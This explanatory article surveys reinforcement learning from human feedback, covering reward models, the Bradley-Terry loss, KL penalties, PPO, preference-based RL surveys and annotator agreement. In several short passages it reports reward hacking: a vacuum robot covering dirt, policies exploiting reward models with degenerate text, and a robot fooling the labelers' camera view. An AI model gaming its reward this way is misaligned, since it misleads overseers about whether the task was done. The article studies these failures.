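# Surveys of learning from human feedback and preference optimization

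## How models learn from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to each of the system's actions, and the system learns by trial and error to increase its reward. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with a reward learned from human judgments, usually comparisons such as "this answer is better than that one". OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used versions of the method on their own language models.

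Models learn from human judgment because good reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy street, and nobody has a formula for doing well at either task. A formula that looks sound can also misfire, as with game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. Text is even harder to score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Neither is correct or incorrect, but most readers will have a favourite. People can also judge work they could not have produced themselves, so comparisons are easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

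*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version of the pipeline that later authors treat as standard. The OpenAI team started from the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

### From a pretrained model to example answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of existing text, adjusting its weights so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*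 (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the fact that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so the model has no basis for telling a preferred output from a poor one.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next, with the same objective but different data. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write the kind of answers they wanted, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The model is usually trained to predict only the tokens of the answer, so it learns to answer questions rather than write them. Later projects use far more examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with about a million, most of them synthetic.

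It helps to think of the model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. Here the action is a whole answer, and the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

Fine-tuning on examples trains a model to imitate good answers one token at a time. This method has two limits that the rest of the pipeline addresses. Someone has to supply a good answer for every prompt, and the training data contains no bad answers marked as bad.

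### Preference pairs and the reward model

To get beyond imitation, the developers have the fine-tuned model write several answers to the same prompt and ask people to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues did this for 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each. Each ranking can be split into pairs of answers, labeled with the one the person preferred, so a ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Pairs from the same prompt are similar, and a reward model overfits when they are scattered through its training data, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

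The labels reflect the views of the people who gave them. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

A reward model turns the pairs into a score. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that, after reading a prompt and an answer, produces a single number. What ties that number to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has an underlying strength, and that people's choices reflect the strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

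P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the prediction is that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

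The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, so a score has no meaning by itself, and comparing scores across different prompts is risky.

The training loss follows directly. For each pair, with the chosen and the rejected answer to prompt x,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Minimizing the loss over the whole set finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the example, if the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the update moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the update moves the scores in the opposite direction. This update is nearly three times as large because its size is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.73 in this case and 0.27 in the first.

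This stage has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that the loss counts every pair alike, however strong the labeler's preference was. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers fit the reward model to compare answers but then use it to train a policy, and a model that compares answers well can still lead to a worse policy than the data would allow.

### Optimizing the policy

In the last step the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here and needed no human labels for them. The quantity to maximize is

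J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers y that the policy π writes to prompts x. The second is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the average. With β at 0.1, this subtracts 0.23 from the reward, so the change helps only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that.

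Without the penalty, the policy drifts towards text that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model has learned mostly from answers that the fine-tuned model wrote, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting text as degenerate outputs that exploit the reward and destroy capabilities. They explain that this form of the penalty blocks such outputs because it grows without limit as the policy puts probability on text to which the reference model assigns almost none. Surveys discuss the milder and more common version of this failure under overoptimization. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off where a program can check the answer, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). That fits the explanation, since such a checker leaves less to exploit.

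The weight β decides how much the reward counts against the starting point. The objective has an exact optimum, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

If the reference model writes each of the two earlier answers, which scored 1.5 and 0.5, half the time, then with β = 1 the best policy writes A, the higher-scoring answer, 73% of the time. With β = 10 it stays close to the reference model and writes A about 52% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it writes A almost always. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, starts from this formula.

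The penalty does not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance only by mixing some ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT and much of the early work carried out this step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO works in rounds. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come, and the difference between that estimate and what actually followed is the token's advantage. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.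 Since generating answers takes a lot of compute, developers take several update steps on each batch, and PPO uses clipping to limit those steps. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 1.2 times as likely as it was when the policy wrote it, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a round, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point over the whole run. PPO needs a lot of memory because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model all have to be loaded at once.

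Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Those results reflect the whole pipeline, including supervised fine-tuning. Comparing InstructGPT with the model that had received only supervised fine-tuning better measures what the preference data and reinforcement learning added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in 73% of those comparisons. OpenAI's own labelers judged the outputs and the prompts came mostly from its customers, but labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

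### Offline and online methods

PPO is an online method because it needs fresh answers from the policy throughout training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train reasoning models, is also online. Offline methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and the basic form of DPO, learn from a fixed set of answers collected beforehand.

Wang and colleagues describe a simple technique that isolates the difference between offline and online training. It samples several solutions from the fine-tuned model for each problem in a set with known answers, discards the wrong ones, and trains on the rest. The method is offline if the sampling happens once, at the start, and online if the solutions come from the current policy. Wang and colleagues credit the online version with continued gains late in training, when the policy has moved so far from the original model that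 the old samples no longer resemble what it writes.

Offline training takes less compute and is simpler to run, because no answers have to be generated or scored during training. But the answers in the dataset may be ones the policy would never give, which leaves the policy's own mistakes uncorrected. Some experimental evidence suggests that the source of the data matters a good deal. Lambert reports a study by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) of how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They separated two features that distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning: training on the model's own outputs, and making bad outputs less likely as well as good ones more likely. Training on the model's own outputs accounted for the whole difference in forgetting, and penalizing bad outputs had no discernible effect. Because the comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, the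 result does not show that an offline method trained on preference pairs would cause as much forgetting.

The two groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. A developer can run DPO, collect new pairs from the improved policy, and run it again; Wang and colleagues class this iterated form as an online method. Ouyang and colleagues also describe repeating the cycle of collecting comparisons and then training, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised model. Papers on language models often use "on-policy" to mean "online". But in the older reinforcement-learning usage that Kaufmann and colleagues follow, an on-policy algorithm trains only on recent samples from the policy, while an off-policy one may also reuse old samples, even as it gathers new ones.

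### What a survey has to supply

The training pipeline has grown since 2022. Tülu 3 trains on a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and then briefly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). By 2026, some developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Each stage now has far more variants than a newcomer could learn about by reading individual papers, which creates demand for surveys. These review articles collect and organize existing work, unlike comparisons, which mainly report new experiments.

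Surveys of this field organize its methods differently. Kaufmann and colleagues organize them by component (the feedback, the collection of labels, the reward model, and the training of the policy) and leave out most methods that don't use a reward model. Wang and colleagues sort algorithms by where the prompts come from, where the answers come from, and how much weight each token gets in the update. They say earlier surveys favored empirical or qualitative comparisons over explaining how the algorithms work, so they rewrite every update rule in a common notation.

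The third is a verdict on which methods work better, and it is the hardest to give. Lambert warns that published results in the field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", and advises reading several papers on a topic before believing any one of them. A method's reported gain depends on the base model, the data, the judge and how carefully the competing method was tuned. Because separate papers make their own choices on all four, comparing their reported gains doesn't show which method would do better under the same conditions.

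## The general surveys, from preference-based reinforcement learning to RLHF

Researchers trained systems on human comparisons for years before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. They called it preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) and used it mostly for robots, board games and small test problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes this work in a single notation. It already contains much of what later surveys say about reward models, under other names.

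### Four problems with written rewards

Wirth and colleagues begin with four reasons why reward functions are hard to write. One is reward hacking, where the system collects the reward without doing the task. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, and so learns to cover the dirt up. Another is reward shaping: a reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and balancing the two is difficult. Some tasks also seem to need infinite rewards. In planning a cancer treatment, avoiding the patient's death should take priority over everything else, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Finally, when a task has several objectives, someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other, usually by trying many weightings and comparing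 the results.

With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to write any of these numbers. It is less clear whether comparisons solve the underlying problems, some of which reappear in the survey's list of open questions.

### The formal setting

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. In the preference-based version, Wirth and colleagues keep the states S, the actions A, the distribution of starting states μ, the transition rule δ and the discount factor γ, which makes later outcomes count for less. They replace the reward with ρ, which gives the probability that the expert prefers one trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) to another. Preferences are probabilistic because experts make mistakes. The learner has no direct access to ρ, only to a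 set of recorded preferences.

Language models fit this description, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and a trajectory is a complete answer.

It is harder to say what a policy should do with the preferences. A policy satisfies the preference for trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 if it is more likely to produce trajectory 1. That condition is too weak, since a tiny difference in probability is enough to meet it, and the recorded preferences may contradict one another anyway. Wirth and colleagues therefore define a loss for each preference, for instance the probability of the rejected trajectory minus that of the preferred one, and add the losses up with weights:

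L(π, ζ) = Σ αᵢ L(π, ζᵢ)

Here ζ is the set of preferences and αᵢ is the importance of the i-th. A designer who wanted to prevent accidents, for example, might give most of the weight to preferences that involve dangerous trajectories. But every algorithm in the survey weights all preferences equally, as the standard reward-model loss for language models still does.

The field was still unsettled in 2013, when Wirth and Fürnkranz published *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the preliminary version of the survey. They complain that there is no common definition of a preference, and much of their paper is about how to derive preferences over policies from preferences over trajectories. They consider calling one policy better than another only if all its trajectories are better, but under this rule no policy is ever better than another if every policy gives every action some small probability.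 A looser rule requires only that one policy's trajectories win more often than they lose, but it allows cycles in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Giving each policy a numerical value avoids these cycles but assumes that such a value exists.

Wirth and Fürnkranz also describe the field as a cycle. A policy produces trajectories, an expert compares them, an algorithm learns from the comparisons, and the improved policy produces new trajectories. They point out that existing methods could already handle most of this cycle, including finding a good policy for a given reward function, and that the new problem was learning a reward function or a policy from comparisons. All the papers they knew of addressed the whole cycle at once, which they thought unnecessary. The InstructGPT pipeline divides the work as they suggested, training a separate reward model and then using off-the-shelf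 reinforcement learning.

### What the algorithms learn

Wirth and colleagues classify algorithms by a series of design choices. The most important is whether the algorithm learns a policy, a preference model, or a utility function from the preferences.

Two of the 15 entries in their summary table learn a policy directly. Wilson and colleagues (2012) keep a probability distribution over policies, sample two, run both, and ask the expert which did better. Policies whose behavior is closer to the preferred trajectory then become more probable. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) avoid this by ranking candidate policies by how often each one's trajectories are preferred. But comparing two policies gives no information about a new one, so they have to keep collecting comparisons.

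Another two entries learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) try out each available action from a sample of states, have the resulting trajectories compared, and train a classifier for every pair of actions. The policy then takes the action that wins the most pairwise votes. The 2013 survey classed these methods as value-based, alongside those that learn a numerical score, and the 2017 survey put them in a separate class.

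The remaining 11 learn a utility function, which gives a trajectory a score and which a later reader would call a reward model. Wirth and colleagues avoid the word "reward" because the estimate shifts as new preferences arrive, and because the expert may be judging by something that no reward function over single steps could express. A utility function can score new trajectories without more feedback from the expert, but its errors carry over into the policy.

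### The loss that language models inherited

The survey's table of losses for fitting a utility function shows where the reward model's training objective came from. Nearly all of them depend on d, the score of the preferred trajectory minus the score of the other. Three of the seven are enough to show the differences:

| Loss | Formula | d = 3 | d = 1 | d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
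| Piecewise linear | −d if d > 0, otherwise −2d | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid, as a log loss | −log(1 / (1 + e^(−d))) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

The hinge loss, the most common in the early papers, is zero for a pair once the preferred option scores at least 1 higher than the other. The piecewise linear loss, which comes from methods that infer rewards from demonstrations, keeps decreasing as the gap widens, so a pair ranked correctly by a gap of 3 can more than offset a pair ranked wrongly by a gap of 1. The sigmoid loss falls between the two, since it also keeps decreasing as the gap widens, but by less and less.

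Wirth and colleagues credit the sigmoid to Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons. Their version of the formula has a constant m in front of d. With m = 1 it is exactly the Bradley-Terry model that InstructGPT's reward model uses. Other values of m only rescale the scores, and a neural network can learn scores on any scale. The same loss therefore works for Atari games and language models, but it is applied to different scores. Christiano and colleagues had a network score each step and added up the scores, while a language-model reward model usually gives one score to the whole answer.

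The survey also describes several older methods that estimate a probability distribution over utility functions and average over it, whereas the standard pipeline fits a single best function. Wirth and colleagues call fitting a single function the more optimistic approach because it ignores uncertainty about what the expert wants. But sampling from the full distribution takes a lot of computation, even for the small models of the time.

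### Credit, queries and dynamics

A preference for one trajectory over another doesn't identify which steps made it better. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and they sort utility functions by how they handle it. With a value-based utility, the expert has to solve the problem by comparing single states and judging how things will turn out from each. A return-based utility scores the whole trajectory without assigning credit to individual steps. A reward-based utility scores each step so that the scores add up to the total, which lets developers use ordinary reinforcement learning and makes the result easier to transfer to a new setting. But it assumes that the expert judges each step only by the information in the state, and this assumption fails when the expert knows more than the policy can observe.

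Wirth and colleagues consider comparisons of whole trajectories the least demanding kind of feedback for people, who can look at what happened. Comparisons of two actions in the same state are easy for the algorithm, which only has to pick the preferred action, but the expert has to foresee the long-term consequences of each.

Trajectories are usually easy to generate and human judgments are harder to get, yet many of the surveyed algorithms ask about every pair they produce. Others optimize the policy fully against the current utility function before each question, which saves questions but can waste a lot of computation on an estimate that is still poor. A compromise is to ask after every round or so of policy improvement. Christiano and colleagues did this, training an ensemble of utility functions on different random samples of the preferences and asking about pairs on which the functions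 disagreed. Choosing questions this way is sensible, but there was little evidence for any such rule in 2017. Wirth and colleagues found no thorough comparison of these rules, only one paper that compared two of its own criteria.

The last choices concern how to improve the policy and what the algorithm may assume about its environment. Direct search over a policy's parameters is simple but typically works only when there are fewer than a hundred. Planning methods need an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action, and small errors in the model may lead them to plans that fail on a real robot. Value-based reinforcement learning makes better use of each trajectory but can become unstable.

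Much of this does not apply to language models. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so there are no dynamics to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that these known dynamics, together with treating the whole answer as a single action, make simpler methods such as DPO possible.

### How much the early experiments showed

Wirth and colleagues report some practical successes, including a robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. Wirth and Fürnkranz built a chess program using preferences drawn from annotated games, in which commentators mark moves as good or bad and positions as better for one side. The program came close to a strong handcrafted evaluation function, but its best results took 2.12 million preferences and relied on 15 features defined in advance.

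Results elsewhere look far better, with 5 to 40 preferences enough to solve typical test problems. But those problems are tiny, and nearly all the preferences came from a program that picked the trajectory with the higher true reward. Such tests show whether an algorithm can recover a known reward from comparisons, but very little about learning from people. Christiano and colleagues took on larger problems and sometimes beat systems trained on the true numerical reward, though according to the survey they needed several hundred preferences.

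Wirth and colleagues conclude that the algorithms could not yet be compared satisfactorily, because papers used different test problems, or the same problem with different noise levels, features and limits on the actions.

Their other open questions show how much the field had assumed:

- No algorithm they knew of could use a preference between trajectories with different starting states, because the preferred one may just have had the easier start.
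- Almost all methods assume that the expert can rank any two trajectories. When one is better on safety and the other on speed, no utility-based method could return a set of policies representing the different trade-offs.
- With every preference weighted equally, no method could guarantee a limit on how badly the policy might behave in the worst case.
- Methods with flexible utility functions either scaled poorly or needed a great many preferences.

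The middle two are the trade-off problem and the cancer-treatment problem from the survey's opening pages. Comparisons removed the need to choose a number, but not the difficulty that the number was supposed to settle. The limit on starting states also applies to language-model training, where the starting state is the prompt and labelers compare only answers to the same prompt. Wirth and colleagues suggest measuring each trajectory against the outcome expected from its starting state.

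### Between the two surveys

In 2021, Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel addressed the complaint about missing comparisons with B-Pref, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. Testing every algorithm on real people would be too slow, and a simulated expert who always picks the trajectory with the higher true reward is unrealistic. B-Pref therefore simulates imperfect teachers, such as ones who sometimes give the wrong answer, and measures both an algorithm's performance and its robustness to these imperfections. This improves on the test problems of 2017, but the teachers are still programs that make only the kinds of mistakes their designers thought of.

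Abdelkareem and colleagues followed in 2022 with a review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. It concentrates on learning a reward model, which had become the dominant approach by then. Kaufmann and colleagues judge the review far less comprehensive than their own survey and say that it partly repeats Wirth and colleagues. In their supporting table, only their own survey covers all five topics, but those topics are close to its chapters, so the comparison was almost certain to favor it.

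### Kaufmann and colleagues redraw the field

Kaufmann and colleagues released their survey in 2023, revised it in April 2024, and published the current version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. They present it as the continuation of the 2017 survey and mostly cover later work.

The change of name needed some explaining. Christiano and colleagues described their own work as preference-based reinforcement learning, yet later authors cite it as a founding paper of RLHF, a term that came into use only around 2021. Some authors reserve the older name for methods that train a policy without a reward model; Wirth and colleagues plainly did not. In the 2024 text, Kaufmann and colleagues settle the matter by the type of feedback:

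| Feedback | PbRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or rankings of trajectories, states or actions | yes | yes |
| Numerical scores, or marking behavior as good or bad | no | yes |
| Corrections, advice on actions, implicit signals, comments in ordinary language | no | yes |

On this reading, RLHF is the wider term. Kaufmann and colleagues say that this is their interpretation of current usage and that others distinguish the terms differently.

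Four criteria decide which methods they include, and each one shuts something out:

- The method learns a reward model and trains the policy on it. This excludes training the policy directly on preferences.
- Human feedback is the only source of information about the goal. This excludes work in which people merely help along a learner that already has a reward function.
- The feedback is interactive and online, meaning that people give it as training proceeds. This excludes learning from demonstrations alone.
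- The method is scalable and asynchronous, so the learner never has to wait for a person. This excludes methods that need someone watching all the time.

These criteria fit the training of a simulated robot better than that of a chatbot. Kaufmann and colleagues give a generic algorithm in which the system repeatedly asks people about its recent behavior, updates the reward model and improves the policy. Because the reward model changes during training, so does the policy's objective, and they discuss remedies such as rescoring old experience after each reward model update. Language-model developers often collect their comparisons in one batch and then leave the reward model fixed, so a strict requirement for interactive feedback would exclude much of their work.

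The emphasis is deliberate. The 2024 text says that language models are not its primary focus. Kaufmann and colleagues have since added a section on language models, but they still say they cover control and robotics most thoroughly because many of the basic techniques began there. This is a drawback for a reader who wants to know how to train a chatbot, but it preserves what the older field learned about choosing questions and dividing credit among steps, which surveys limited to language models can easily miss.

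Of the four requirements, the reward model is the most consequential. Kaufmann and colleagues defend it on the practical grounds that developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it separately, and use it to learn from behavior that nobody has labeled. They add that hardly anyone trained policies directly on preferences for a long time, until language-model researchers returned to the approach.

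They also describe the 2017 survey as mainly about methods that learn policies without a reward model, but 11 of the 15 entries in its summary table learn a utility function. The description is more defensible if "reward model" means something that scores single steps, because several of those utility functions score only whole trajectories or long-term prospects. But most language-model reward models wouldn't qualify under that definition either, because they score whole answers.

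The same survey returns to the excluded methods in its chapter on policy learning, which divides the subject into adapting standard reinforcement learning to a learned reward and optimizing the policy directly. Direct optimization gets about a page in the 2024 text. That page names DPO and more than half a dozen related methods, mentions a more general objective that includes DPO as a special case, and refers readers to Wirth and colleagues for the older policy-learning and preference-model methods. DPO came out in 2023, the same year as the survey's first version, and was already too prominent in language-model training to leave out.

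## What surveys say about human feedback and its collection

Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF to include many kinds of feedback, but language-model developers mostly collect one, the choice between two answers. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) say in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons have become so common that people often take RLHF to mean only learning from human preferences. They reviewed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 on how people teach AI agents, and they argue that developers should use a much wider range of feedback.

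### The kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues classify feedback along nine dimensions. Kaufmann and colleagues adapt an earlier version of that framework and use six attributes:

- Arity is the number of things the person judges at once.
- Involvement is whether the person watches, acts, or shares control with the system.
- Granularity is the size of what the person judges, from a single step to a whole episode. Wirth's distinction between action, state and trajectory preferences partly belongs here.
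- Abstraction is whether the judgment concerns the behavior itself or some feature of it, such as speed.
- Explicitness is whether the person means to give feedback at all.
- Intent is whether the person is evaluating, instructing, describing, or just pursuing their own goals.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler division that suits chatbots better. Feedback either compares several answers or describes a property of one answer. Comparisons are easier for people to give, but descriptions carry more information.

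| Feedback | What the person does | What the algorithm receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | One ordered pair | How much better, and why |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | An ordered pair for every two answers | The gaps between answers, and the reasons |
| Rating | Scores one answer, say from 1 to 7 | A number | A common standard across people and days |
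| Binary approval | Marks one answer as good or bad | A yes or a no | All degrees in between |
| Correction | Rewrites the answer, or takes over from a robot | A better version | Which of the changes mattered most |
| Critique in words | Explains what is wrong | Text that needs interpreting | Whatever the interpretation misses |
| Implicit signal | Frowns, gestures, or stops the robot | A measurement that needs interpreting | Certainty about what the person meant |

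Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. Votes from approval buttons are volunteered, and a chatbot user who presses "thumbs down" probably feels strongly about the answer, so these votes are not a random sample of opinions. A developer also has to decide whether to count the absence of a vote as mild approval.

A correction is easy to convert into the standard format, since the developer can pair the edited answer with the original and label the edit as preferred. Comments are harder to convert. The simplest method uses a sentiment classifier to score each comment −1, 0 or +1, which discards nearly everything the person wrote. Kaufmann and colleagues describe newer work in which a language model reads people's comments and rewrites the reward function as Python code. For facial reactions, Cui and colleagues (2021) first gave people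 an incentive to want a known outcome, learned how their reactions related to it, and then used that mapping on other tasks.

Some of these formats address a problem Wirth and colleagues left open, which is that no method could use comparisons between trajectories with different starting points. A person can instead judge progress within a single trajectory, by marking moments where a robot gets closer to its goal or by sketching a curve of how well it is doing. However, people may mark short-term actions that are easy to judge and neglect the long-term result.

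### One formula for all of them

Jeon and colleagues (2020) proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and both Kaufmann and colleagues and Metz and colleagues build on the idea. If u(c) is the value of option c to the person, then

P(person chooses c) ∝ e^(β · u(c))

When the options are two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra constant β. When the feedback is an emergency stop, the options are to let the robot continue or to halt it at some moment, and halting has the same value as a trajectory in which the robot stands still from then on.

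The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, from chance at β = 0 to near certainty when β is large. If β is the same for all labels, it only rescales the scores, like the constant m in Christiano and colleagues' loss. When a developer combines feedback from several people or of several kinds, the relative values of β determine how much weight each gets. Ghosal and colleagues (2023) found that estimating β accurately improved reward learning, and that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are highly reliable and less informative otherwise. But they estimated β from people's feedback on a goal that the researchers already knew, which is impossible for most real tasks.

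### Are comparisons better than ratings?

The usual justification for comparisons is that people find them easier than ratings and give them more consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues make both claims. They support the first with a 2024 paper by a different Wang and colleagues, which found comparisons easier to supply even for a foundation model standing in for a person. They support the second with Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), who found less bias and subjectivity in comparisons. A plausible reason is that someone rating a single answer has to judge it against an imagined standard, which may shift as they see more answers, whereas someone comparing two answers can judge them against each other.

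Some recent data also give reason to doubt ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person scored similar prompts differently. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they rated, and the median PluriHarms annotator did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts weren't identical. The figures also don't show that the same people would have been more consistent if they had compared answers instead.

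A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a seven-point rating can carry up to 2.8. Tien and colleagues (2023) found that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to causal confusion, where the model rewards an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany the preferred behavior. Askell and colleagues (2021) got better results from rankings than from binary comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues, who did early work on training language models from preferences, point out that a labeler has to read the context anyway, so choosing among more answers makes better use of that time.

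Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats more directly and found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators. So the format changes the labels, but the result doesn't show which format is closer to what people want. Psychologists have found that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so there may be no settled preference for either format to recover.

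The claim about ease therefore has better support than the claim about reliability. Researchers could test reliability by having the same people rate and compare the same answers on two occasions, then checking whether the ratings or the comparisons were more consistent.

### Instructions, annotators and agreement

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions developers face when collecting labels: whom to hire, what to tell them, how to check their work, and how to combine their judgments. It compares current pipelines and finds that these choices differ greatly, for reasons that technical reports often state only partly or not at all.

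For InstructGPT, one of the better-documented cases, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Their screening test favored people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The researchers gave these labelers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The labelers also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted.

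The usual check on label quality is how often two people give the same label. The table includes agreement figures from *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, based on 300 samples.

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | In Kaufmann and colleagues' 2024 text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, choice of four | Researchers with each other | about 60% | yes |
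| Ziegler and colleagues, choice of four | Researchers with paid labelers | 38% or 46%, depending on the task | yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Researchers with paid labelers | 77% | yes |
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | yes |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% | no |
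| TaP | Human annotators with each other | almost 80% | no |

Guessing would give 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, so Ziegler's 38% is poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers, giving them feedback and staying in close contact with them, and reached 77% agreement. Jiang and colleagues also recommend close contact, but their chapters on the sources and formats of feedback include no agreement rates.

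Kaufmann and colleagues mention that the InstructGPT labelers reached 72.6% agreement after screening, but they leave out the figure for the held-out labelers, who were not screened and agreed with each other more often. Without that figure, readers might conclude that screening helped.

Agreement of 73% also limits how accurately a reward model can predict labelers' choices. If each labeler independently gives the majority's answer 84% of the time on every pair, two labelers agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, and a reward model that always predicts the majority's answer matches 84% of individual labels. If the pairs are instead a mixture of obvious cases and pure toss-ups, the best possible score is only 73%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups,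 trained on four and tested on the fifth, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. The reward models therefore generalized well to new labelers from the same pool, though the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much they could still improve.

Labels with high agreement can still be wrong, because labelers can make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that labelers tend to favor assertive answers over factual ones, since checking facts takes outside help. Labelers can also favor flattering answers. In an earlier robotics experiment, the system learned behavior that only looked good from the labelers' camera angle. Fatigue, the order of the questions and earlier examples also affect choices. The Bradley-Terry model treats all these errors as random noise, but a bias that most labelers share will shift the scores in one direction, and collecting more labels won't remove it.

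Filtering out noisy labels may matter less than expected. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping the labels people were unsure of generally did not improve the reward model.

### Choosing the questions

Wirth and colleagues found almost no evidence about which questions a system should ask people. Kaufmann and colleagues, drawing on a larger literature, list what a good rule for choosing questions might consider: how uncertain the reward model is, whether the current policy would produce the behavior in question, how easy the question is to answer, how good and varied the examples are, and how long the person has to wait.

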